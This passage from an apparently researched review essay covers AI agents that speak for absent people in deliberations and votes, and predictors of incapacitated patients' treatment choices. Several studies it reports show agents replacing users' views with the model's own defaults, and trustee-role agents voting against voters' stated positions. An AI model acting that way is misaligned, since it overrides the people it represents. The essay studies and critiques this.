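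A strict judge can still be useful for training if it ranks plans in roughly the right order, since the model learns from differences between the plans' scores. The experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. The scores would be less useful for deciding whether a particular plan is good enough to carry out, because each score also depends on how strict the judge is.

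## Agents that speak for absent people in group decisions

In many group decisions, most of the people affected never attend the meeting. An agent can learn an absent person's views in advance, then state opinions and rank the group's proposals on their behalf. The agent's mistakes are harder to spot than a wrong rating in a news app, because the outcome also depends on what everyone else wants and how the group combines their views.

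Suppose a town is discussing whether to close a shopping street to cars. Nadia supports this as long as delivery vans can still get in. She can't attend, so she talks to an agent for ten minutes, and it then speaks for her in the discussion.

### Predicting rankings from a paragraph

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, predicts people's votes while they are still taking part. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the next steps in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* One language model writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32. A second, the *reward model*, uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each statement, which gives a predicted ranking of the statements for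 every member.

The system then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, and shows the group the winner. Members write critiques, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an earlier system that combined predicted agreement scores instead. Scores are easier to manipulate than rankings because people can gain influence by exaggerating their likes or dislikes.

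In the Habermas Machine, the paragraph a person writes is the statement and the reward model is the interpreter. Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, and so give them less influence. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. People using the Habermas Machine can at least see the result and object to it, which an absent person can't do at the time.

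### Judging a representative by the outcome

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define what would make such an agent faithful. Requiring it to use the person's exact words would be too strict, since two differently worded comments can have the same effect on a group. Comparing comments one at a time could also be too lenient, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion. They therefore judge the representative by the group's decision, which should be equivalent to the one the person's own participation would have produced. The gap between the two is:

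gap = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω̃)])

ω is the decision when people take part themselves, and ω̃ is the decision when agents replace some or all of them. Q gives each participant's payoff from a decision, E is the average over possible outcomes, and L measures the difference. The maximum covers all the decision procedures and payoff functions under consideration, so a representative has to perform well under each of them.

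To test this, Jarrett and colleagues used 1,662 discussions in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom had followed the Habermas Machine's procedure. They trained language models on 1,332 of the discussions to write each person's critique of the draft statement. In the other 330, they replaced either one person's critique or everyone's with the model's version, then had the mediator write the revised statement again. Another model estimated how much each person would agree with the new statement.

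Critiques from the trained models reduced the estimated agreement little or not at all, while critiques from untrained models reduced it significantly. In one discussion, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique included the same concern, but the smaller one's only praised the draft. People's opinions and critiques on other questions were more useful than their demographics for predicting what they would write.

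The task was easier than representing Nadia, because participants had already written their own opinions on the question. Also, nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the new group statements. Jarrett and colleagues intended the agents for simulations that help design decision procedures, and don't recommend using them to replace people in real decisions.

Their definition also allows an agent to succeed by luck. If Nadia's agent doesn't mention delivery vans but four neighbors ask for the vans to be exempt, the group may still reach the decision she wanted. In the experiment, the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest. When only one critique was replaced, a judge model found the resulting group statements about equally close to the originals, whichever model wrote the replacement. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood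 the person, particularly in a large group.

### From an interview to a vote

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, report on a public website where agents join discussions without their users. The process has four steps:

1. The agent interviews the user and saves what it learns in a *memory*, a free-text document that it uses in every discussion.
2. At regular intervals, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.
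3. Agents propose statements that the group might agree on. Each agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
4. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or any statement the agent proposed, and the site recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows the user one recent action that a judge model considers likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

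Each step can lose information from the one before. Suppose Nadia mentions delivery vans in her interview, but the agent doesn't save this. This is an interpretation failure, because Nadia supplied the information, and longer interviews wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Someone who compared only the memory with the opinion would mistake it for a specification failure, because the memory doesn't mention vans.

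### When the model's own views fill the gaps

An agent with little information about a person still has to write something, unless it declines to take part. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, assume that it falls back on the model's default:

expected view = λθ + (1 − λ)μ

θ is the person's view as a number, μ is the default, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose Nadia's support for closing the street is 80 out of 100, the default is 50 and λ is 0.6. Her agent will on average express 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68.

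The effect on the group depends on the other members' positions. If the only other member is at 20, their agent expresses 32 and the average is 50, the same as without agents. If the other member is at 90, their agent expresses 74 and the average falls from 85 to 71. Errors toward the same default cancel out in a divided group but add up when people agree. In Chen and colleagues' model, people on the same side of the default also tend to reveal less, because each can rely on the other to pull the decision their way.

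Habermolt's data suggest that something like this happens in practice. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 as the maximum.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to the others, with a rank correlation of 0.15.

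Similarity is only indirect evidence that the model has replaced people's views with its own. The users may agree with each other, since people who join an experimental site for AI agents probably have much in common. Only 33 opinions came from users who were interviewed on the topic, and those users may have had stronger or more unusual views than the rest. Agents also had instructions to state a clear position in the first sentence, which encourages similar openings. Varied opinions aren't necessarily accurate either, because an agent that invented views at random would look very distinctive. To check accuracy, the researchers would need users' own answers for comparison, such as opinions they wrote before seeing their agent's version.

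If defaults are the cause, both specification and interpretation can be at fault. A memory that contains nothing about a topic is a specification failure. But the instructions told agents to say they had no clear position in such cases, so an agent that wrote a generic opinion anyway also failed as an interpreter. All but one of the agents in the extreme discussion had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory, but the threshold was 200 characters, or about two sentences, so many of these memories may have contained nothing relevant.

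A later test on the site has the same limitation. Two judge models compared Habermolt's winning statements from ten discussions with statements that a single model had written directly from all the opinions. For each agent, the judges picked the statement that better represented the user. Counting only consistent verdicts, one judge picked Habermolt's statement 62% of the time and the other 93%. But the judges' only information about the users was the agents' memories and opinions, so any default in those would have counted as the user's view.

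### How often users correct their agents

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 did not necessarily approve, since they were absent when their agents acted and some may never have read what the agents wrote.

Low and colleagues collected only 15 written complaints, but these give a better idea of what goes wrong. About half followed an email asking users to review risky actions. Some users wanted to soften absolute claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others wanted to add a second position the agent had left out, and one found the text too complicated to understand.

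The developers' instructions could explain the first two kinds of complaint. They prohibited phrases such as "on the other hand" and told agents not to present both sides. An agent that followed them would turn a qualified view into a firm one, even if it remembered everything the person had said. If Nadia said "close the street, but let the vans in", the agent might leave out the part she cared about most. That would be an interpretation failure caused by the instructions.

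Corrections didn't always work. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted this in its rewrite but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. Even when a correction is saved in the agent's memory, opinions the agent has already submitted in similar discussions don't change. The site also can't distinguish users who are correcting a misreading from users who have changed their minds, and only a misreading is evidence against the agent.

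### How people feel about being represented

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to compare being represented with taking part themselves. Each person went through three processes, in random order, for dividing a budget among four priorities on an AI policy topic such as privacy. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget without a discussion.

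On a scale from 1 to 10, satisfaction averaged 7.6 when people took part themselves, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single system. Participants generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately, but one felt that it "was steamrolled". This suggests that an agent can report someone's views correctly and still concede where the person would not have.

An agent can also argue too hard for the person it represents. In simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions to agents representing invented people. On average, the final budget overlapped with the represented person's preferred budget by 75.0%, compared with 68.8% for budgets from groups that the person wasn't in. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Moving from the most to the least cooperative setting would add about 3 percentage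 points of overlap, half the benefit of being represented. Two people with identical views could therefore get different results because of how they instructed their agents. By Jarrett and colleagues' standard, an agent that argues much harder than its user would have is also unfaithful, although the user may be delighted with it.

Participation can also change what people want. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of this shift is probably inconsistency, since few people would divide a budget the same way twice. But to match the outcome of real participation, an agent may have to predict how the discussion would have changed the person's mind.

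Models seem to be bad at simulating how people's views change when they discuss an issue. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared simulated people with participants in America in One Room, a project in which Americans discussed policy after reading balanced information. No model changed its answers the way the participants did. GPT-5.1's simulated people became more hostile toward the opposing party, while the real participants became less hostile.

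### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should follow the voters' views. A *delegate* votes as the people they represent would vote, while a *trustee* uses their own judgment about what would be best for those people. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

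*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's role affects its votes. GPT-4o generated fictional biographies for 100 American voters. Four models then voted on their behalf on contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food.

In the delegate role, a model predicted how the voter would vote. In one version of the trustee role, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes or a no, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the estimates:

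U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

The vote went to the option with the higher total. An α of 1 gives every period equal weight, and a lower α gives earlier periods more weight. Suppose a carbon tax scores 30 in the first period and 70 in each of the other five, while rejecting it scores 60 in every period. With α = 1, the tax wins by 380 to 360. With α = 0.5, it loses by 98 to 118. The estimates are the same in both cases, so the vote depends on how much weight the trustee gives to later periods, which the voter may never have discussed.

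The researchers also asked each model for its default vote on every policy, without describing a voter. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched that default, with the trustee giving most weight to the long term.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |

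Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92% on average across the models. Most of the overall shift came from voters whose expected views differed most from the defaults. Agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% among Republican voters and fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) similarly found that Republican agents changed their attitudes more than the others in debates between agents with assigned political views.

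On topics where experts largely agree, three of the four models also moved toward the expert position when acting as trustees. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording. This is weak evidence for using trustees, because the models' defaults already matched the experts on every one of these policies. The same tendency to fall back on the default would also produce this shift, so the experiment can't show that the models were using expert knowledge to serve the voter.

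The shift on contested policies may not be bias either. A trustee might reasonably conclude that a voter on a low income would gain from a government pension, whatever the voter thinks of it. Because the voters are invented, nobody can compare the delegate's predictions with their actual votes, or see from their later lives whether the trustee was right. The four models are also old, and newer ones may differ in how much they rely on their defaults.

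### What counts as a misreading

Suppose Tom tells his agent that he opposes closing a street to cars because he drives to the shops. The agent votes to close it because it estimates that, over 30 years, cleaner air will benefit him more than parking would. If Tom asked for a delegate, the agent clearly misinterpreted him, since he had stated his position. If he asked for a trustee, the vote may be correct, and an agent that only repeated his objection would not have done its job.

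The agent needs a role, and if Tom's statement doesn't give it one, the developers have usually chosen it for him. Habermolt instructs its agents to express the user's opinion and not their own. This makes them delegates, so any default opinion that the user doesn't share is an error. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a stricter system, which simulates discussions between lawmakers. Each agent has to start from its lawmaker's recorded vote, so the model supplies reasons for the position but can't choose it.

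The two roles also need different reference answers. A delegate's vote can be compared with the person's own vote on the same day. One option for a trustee is to compare its vote with the one the person would cast after studying the issue. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that could eventually vote this way for people who own shares through investment funds. These investors rarely vote themselves, and only 2% of those eligible joined a trial in which the fund company Vanguard let them choose a voting policy.

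Researchers could collect both kinds of reference answer by having people vote, study the issue and vote again. An agent that matched the first vote would be a good delegate, and one that matched the second would be closer to a good trustee. But Burke's trustee could overrule even what an informed person wants, and researchers would then have no answer from that person to score the agent against.

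## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors usually turn to a relative. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the relative should make the decision the patient would have made. The relative has to interpret things the patient said over the years and apply them to a treatment they may never have discussed. Researchers have measured how well relatives do this, which provides a human baseline for language models.

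In substituted judgment, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

### What advance directives leave out

An *advance directive* is a document recording the treatments a person would want if they could no longer decide. Most people never write one. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) that existing directives often don't address the situation the patient ends up in.

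Suppose Rosa writes that she doesn't want "to be kept alive by machines". Years later she has pneumonia and is too ill to decide, and her doctors expect that a few days on a ventilator would let her go home. This is a specification failure, because her sentence could rule out any ventilator or only permanent dependence on one. If she had added "unless I'm likely to recover" and her son still refused the ventilator, it would be an interpretation failure.

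Medical records are an unreliable substitute, because even someone who read them perfectly would often get the patient's wishes wrong. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

### How often relatives are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes the main evidence on relatives, a review of 16 studies. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of a patient and a *surrogate*, the relative or other person who would decide for the patient. Patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake up, and the question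 is whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops.

Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. The scenarios had to be hypothetical because unconscious patients can't say what they would choose. Surrogates may do worse in real emergencies, when they are under stress and have to absorb complicated medical facts.

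Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Perhaps the discussions didn't cover the decisions in the scenarios, or perhaps surrogates heard what the patient wanted and still predicted something else. The studies don't show which explanation is correct.

Some of the errors must also come from the patients. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so even an ideal surrogate would make mistakes. This doesn't put the retest ceiling at 70%, because the figure is a share of patients, not of answers.

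The same article is too harsh in describing surrogates as no more reliable than chance, since random answers to yes-or-no questions would be right 50% of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues used opinion surveys to construct a more useful comparison, a rule that ignores the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they would refuse it otherwise.

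In the scenarios where the researchers could apply both methods, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than the rest, which probably explains why the surrogates did better than 68%. Knowing the patient therefore gave surrogates no overall advantage over a general rule about Americans. The surrogates may still have known things the rule missed, because two equally accurate predictors can make different mistakes.

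### From population averages to a patient's own writings

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preference from the answers of similar people.

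Critics objected that such a prediction could be accurate and still fail to respect the patient, because it would rest on other people's preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a personalized version, the P4. It would be a language model *fine-tuned* (trained further) on one person's emails, social media posts, health records or answers to questionnaires. Developers could give medically relevant texts more weight by training the model on them more times.

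Earp and colleagues illustrate the need with a 26-year-old woman, S, who has been in a vegetative state for six months. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The population predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse it. A P4 might find signs in her own writings that she would want it. The P4 would also estimate how certain she would be and how she would want others to reach the decision, including how much say her family should have.

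### Tests on people's choices

Nobody had completed and formally tested a P4 of this kind by April 2026, so the available evidence comes from related systems.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographics, one on data that health records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best model was 70.6% accurate. The models were conventional statistical predictors, not language models interpreting what people had said.

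Cheng did use a language model, GPT-4, but gave it earlier choices instead of statements. It predicted 20 choices between treatments from 28 others with 70.5% accuracy. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the choices of real people who had had cancer, so the result shows that GPT-4 can pick up patterns in such choices, but not how well it would predict a real patient's choices.

The closest test of a model reading people's own statements is a small workshop study by Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025). *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* asked 15 people aged 40 and over to train an agent to decide about resuscitation for them. Participants selected their goals from a list, such as avoiding suffering, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, they made their own decision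 and gave reasons before seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, also received their decision, reasons and feedback from the previous scenario.

Sim and colleagues report 86.7% agreement, measured by whether participants accepted the recommendation after reading the agent's explanation. In 9 of the 75 cases, participants had originally chosen the opposite. The explanation may have reminded them of something they cared about or persuaded them to change their minds, but an unconscious patient can't reconsider in either way.

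Compared with the decisions participants made beforehand, the agent was right in 56 cases, or 75%. Simple predictions that involve no reading do almost as well:

| Prediction | All five scenarios | Last four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56 of 75 | 44 of 60 |
| The most common answer in each scenario | 53 of 75 | 41 of 60 |
| The person's own previous answer | – | 43 of 60 |

With 15 people, these differences are too small to mean anything. The study was designed to find out what roles people would accept for such an agent, so it is a weak test of accuracy, and newer models may do better. But the study gives no evidence that people's stated goals and reasons made the agent much more accurate.

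### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that better technology would not fix the P4's problems. The paper's example is a patient called Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. She might survive on life support but would be completely paralyzed, and she left no directive.

Perhaps Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than living like that. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could learn the same thing by reading the message. They would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious. Fine-tuning removes this context, so the P4 is unnecessary and worse than the message.

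Or Alice may never have written anything relevant. The P4 will still answer, based on what its underlying model learned from other people's writing. Her family might trust this guess because the system was trained on her words, especially if it imitates her style.

A record that contains nothing relevant is a specification failure, and no interpreter can repair it. An interpreter could answer correctly only by luck or by knowing about the general population. If the record contains what is needed, the only remaining risks are interpretation failure and changes in Alice's views. A P4 adds an interpreter whose mistakes can go unnoticed.

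In Marchegiani's third version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she often repeated this. More recently, she confided doubts to a friend but kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often. That would be an interpretation failure, because a careful reader would give more weight to the recent private messages.

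Marchegiani proposes an alternative, a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which would search the patient's records and show relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, grouped by whether they support or oppose treatment. The family and doctors would then decide.

The retriever would not invent an answer, but it would still have to interpret the patient's messages. In Marchegiani's sample output, signing up as an organ donor counts as a sign that Alice may not have wanted life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" counts as a sign that she may have. Neither conclusion follows from the evidence, and many organ donors would want every chance of recovery first. The retriever could also miss the one message that mattered, and the family would have no way of knowing.

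People may also interpret the passages poorly. Surrogates were no more accurate at predicting a patient's choices after discussing treatment with the patient, though a dated message may be more useful than a remembered conversation. Marchegiani reports no test of the retriever. An obvious test would be to ask relatives to predict a person's choices with and without the retrieved passages.

### Evidence in many small pieces

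The dilemma is most convincing when the patient left either a clear statement or no evidence at all. Many records probably fall between the two, with remarks about independence, pain, hospitals and other people's illnesses that prove little individually but may be informative together.

Suppose Alice seems equally likely to accept or refuse treatment. Her records contain ten remarks, each 1.25 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse as from someone who would accept. One such remark raises the probability that she would refuse from 50% to 56%, which a relative could reasonably ignore. If the remarks are independent, all ten together give:

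odds of refusing = 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 to 1

That is a probability of about 90%. The records here contain enough information, but a family reading the passages one by one could easily miss it, so a predictor would still be useful.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Ten complaints from the same bad week in hospital may provide little more evidence than one. The same is true of Alice's many repetitions of her church's teaching, and a predictor that counted each one separately would become far too confident.

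Some evidence suggests that small clues can add up. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiment, a small neural network combined a person's earlier choices well but the language models did not, so a P4 might not be the right tool for this. Ordinary messages may also contain fewer useful clues, since Su and colleagues found no passage that helped decide most of the cases GPT-5 got wrong.

Marchegiani could reply that the figure of 1.25 presumably comes from how other people who made similar remarks chose. The prediction would then rest partly on population statistics, and Marchegiani counts evidence as individual only if it directly expresses the patient's beliefs or commitments. But a sister who reads "I hate depending on people" also uses her knowledge of other people to work out what that implies about a feeding tube. Interpreting any remark that doesn't mention the treatment requires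 some general knowledge of this kind. The objection is therefore strong against a model that ignores the patient's words, but weaker against one that uses general knowledge to interpret them.

### The defenders' reply

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers earlier critics of the P4. It came out a month before Marchegiani's article, but some of those critics had already raised parts of the same argument. Two of them, Starke and Jox, had warned that a P4 could fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. They say only experiments can settle how serious the problem is.

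That is reasonable when the patient's data contain relevant evidence that the model underuses. When they contain none, stronger fine-tuning can only make the model sound more like the patient. The P4 would need to detect such cases and either give no answer or label its answer as a population estimate.

Earp and colleagues also suggest that a P4 could give reasons that people can check, such as an email from 1990 in which a patient, John, said he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. This would meet much of Marchegiani's demand for transparency, but only if the system retrieved the actual email. A fine-tuned model cannot reliably trace its answer to a particular text, and it could produce a convincing reason that played no part in the prediction. A combined system could retrieve dated passages, base its prediction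 on them, and show the family both the passages and the prediction.

The model might give too little weight even to a real quotation. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study, found that clinical language models differ in their default values and in how far a patient's stated preference changes their recommendations. The study tested recommendations, not predictions of what a patient would choose, but a P4 could have the same weakness.

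Both sides of the debate about accuracy misread Park and colleagues' interview study. The 85% accuracy in its first version is normalised, meaning that the raw accuracy was divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The raw accuracies for interviews in the current version are below 70%. Earp and colleagues cite the 85% and suggest that a P4 with similar accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. Marchegiani cites the study as 84% correct and doubts that a fine-tuned model could match it. If patients repeated 85% of their own answers, the surrogates' 68% accuracy would become 80% when normalised the same way.

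The defenders' case doesn't depend on such high accuracy, however, because a predictor that only equaled the average surrogate could be a real improvement for patients who have no relative or friend to speak for them. Earp and colleagues also note that decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success. Many people seem open to a predictor. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want one used if a car accident left them unable to decide.

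To test a P4, Earp and colleagues propose asking competent people about hypothetical scenarios and comparing the P4's predictions with those of the people's surrogates. Where possible, researchers would also study patients shortly before they lost capacity, and again if they recovered. But a patient's answer after recovery is an imperfect check on the prediction, because the illness may have changed what they want.

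The proposed tests also don't quite match what the P4 is meant to predict. Earp and colleagues say it should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose something else. Their example is someone who would refuse intravenous medicine only because of a morbid fear of needles. If that patient had refused the medicine in the hypothetical scenario, the test would count a P4's recommendation of it as an error, even though the P4 would be doing what its designers want.

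## Tests that separate a poor statement from a poor reading

The main studies cover subjects from news preferences to end-of-life care, but none measured the person's inconsistency, the gaps in the statement and the model's misreading together. When the model gives probabilities, its average error is exactly the sum of these three parts. Researchers cannot calculate the parts directly. They can estimate each one with a suitable test, but every test can mislead.

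### Splitting the error into three parts

Let X be the case to decide, such as a headline, and S the statement. Θ (theta) stands for the person's lasting preferences, and Y is the answer they give on the day. The interpreter receives X and S and assigns a probability q to each possible answer. Its *log loss* is −log₂ q(Y), which depends only on the probability assigned to the person's actual answer. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 100%, 1 bit for 50% and 3.3 bits for 10%, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

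The best possible reading, p, gives each answer its true frequency among everyone who would supply the same statement and face the same case. Even this reading has an average loss of H(Y|X,S), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the case and the statement. Any other interpreter loses more. The extra loss is the *divergence* D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), and E is its average over people and cases:

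average log loss = H(Y|X,S) + E[D(p‖q)]

The term H(Y|X,S) mixes gaps in the statement with the person's inconsistency. If the best reader also learned Θ, the uncertainty would shrink by I(Y;Θ|X,S), the information about the answer that the preferences contain and the statement lacks. The uncertainty left over, H(Y|X,Θ), is the person's own inconsistency. The full split is:

average log loss = H(Y|X,Θ) + I(Y;Θ|X,S) + E[D(p‖q)]

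The terms measure, in order, own inconsistency, specification failure and interpretation failure. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the general rule behind this split for any two levels of information where one includes the other. Here the lower level is the case and the statement, and the higher level adds the person's preferences.

In an invented example, someone types "I like technology news", and a model predicts whether they would say yes to a headline about an AI company's share price. Of all the people who would type that sentence, 70% would say yes on a given day. Each person gives their usual answer 95% of the time. The model gives yes a probability of 90%.

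| Source of the loss | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Own inconsistency | Entropy of a 95–5 split | 0.286 |
| Lost by the statement | Entropy of a 70–30 split, minus 0.286 | 0.595 |
| Misreading by the model | 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.1) | 0.222 |
| Total | | 1.103 |

Guessing 50% for every answer would lose exactly 1 bit, so the model does worse than a coin flip. Yet the model and the best reader would both choose yes and be right 70% of the time. The 0.222 bits come entirely from overconfidence, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no misreading.

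Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's rule also divides the misreading term in two. One part is poor calibration, which a developer can correct, for instance by lowering every 90% prediction to 70%. The other is information in the statement that the model didn't use, which no such correction can restore. For example, a predictor that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated if half of all answers are yes, but it is still poor if the available information would have justified 90% in some cases and 10% in others.

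The proportions also depend on the scoring method. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability of yes and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). In the same example, its three terms are 0.0475, 0.1625 and 0.04. The statement accounts for 65% of the total by this score and 54% by log loss, so an exact percentage means little unless the scoring method is given.

### What the split assumes

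The formula holds only if giving the statement doesn't change the person's preference or later answers. But people may settle on a view during the interview, or answer the test cases to match what they said. If they answer to match, the statement predicts answers that their lasting preferences don't, and the three terms add up to more than the real loss. The GATE study found no overall shift in people's answers after questioning, though its check was limited.

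The best possible reading is also that of an ideal reader who knows how people who write a given statement tend to answer. One GATE participant's rule for email addresses wrongly excluded ".edu", which is a specification failure if the reader takes the rule literally. But an ideal reader might know that people who write such rules often forget universities, and accept a ".edu" address anyway. Under the formula, the model's rejection of that address would then count as a misreading instead of a specification failure.

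All three terms are averages over many people and cases. They can't tell one reader of the news app why one headline went wrong.

### Asking the person again

A retest estimates the first term, the inconsistency in people's answers. If people give their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability r, two independent answers match with probability r² + (1 − r)². For r = 0.95, that is 90.5%. So if 90.5% of answers match in a study, the inconsistency is about 0.286 bits, assuming that everyone is equally consistent.

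People may really change their minds if there is a long gap before the retest, but if the gap is short, they may remember their first answers and seem more consistent than they are. A retest also doesn't detect mistakes that people repeat, such as misunderstanding the question the same way both times.

Asking people again only where the model was wrong, to see whether they really disagree with it, would overstate the model's accuracy. In the invented example, about 16% of the wrong predictions would turn out right on the second asking, and accuracy would appear to rise from 70% to almost 75%. But about 7% of the correct predictions would turn out wrong if researchers checked them too, and the two changes cancel exactly. A retest of Su and colleagues' participants should therefore cover all their answers, not only the 453 errors.

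### Changing the reader

Researchers can estimate misreading by giving the same statement to a different reader. If the new reader predicts better, the old one may have failed to use something in the statement, or the new one may know more about people in general. The second explanation could account for Claude Opus 5.5's advantage over GPT-4o on Park and colleagues' interviews. Researchers therefore also need to score each reader without the statement, so they can compare how much it improves each one's predictions.

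Comparing a model with the best reader tried so far gives only a minimum for how much the model misread, because a better reader might find more in the statement. If every model fails on the same case, the statement may be insufficient, or the models may share a blind spot. People are useful additional readers because they probably make different mistakes. They should be strangers to the person who made the statement, since a sister who predicts well from a transcript may be relying on what she already knows about the person. If the strangers fail too, that is only weak evidence that the statement is insufficient, because even relatives who predicted patients' treatment choices did no better than a general rule.

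### Misreading a request and failing to carry it out

A reader can understand exactly what someone wants and still make the wrong decision. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) measured errors in understanding and errors in answering separately by giving five open models the same 6,629 factual questions. Each model answered the question in one call and chose the best description of the task in separate calls. The options were the intended task, a similar but wrong task, and "none of these".

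In 56.4% of cases, the model identified the task correctly but its answer failed. In 1.4%, it misidentified the task but its answer passed. These passes made up 32% of all misreadings. On five of the six datasets, answers failed almost as often after a correct reading as after a misreading, with the two rates within five percentage points of each other. A wrong answer was therefore almost no evidence that the model had misunderstood the question.

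The rate of misreading differed much more between models, from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano on identical questions. Much of Nemotron's excess involved the last option on the list, but when the correct description came first or second, the highest rate was still 3.8 times the lowest.

Factual questions require knowledge that a news filter may not need, so the 56.4% figure won't apply to preferences, but the distinction still does. If a statement is sufficient and the model lacks the knowledge to apply it, the error still counts as an interpretation failure, though clearer wording won't help a model that doesn't know, for example, which companies make AI chips.

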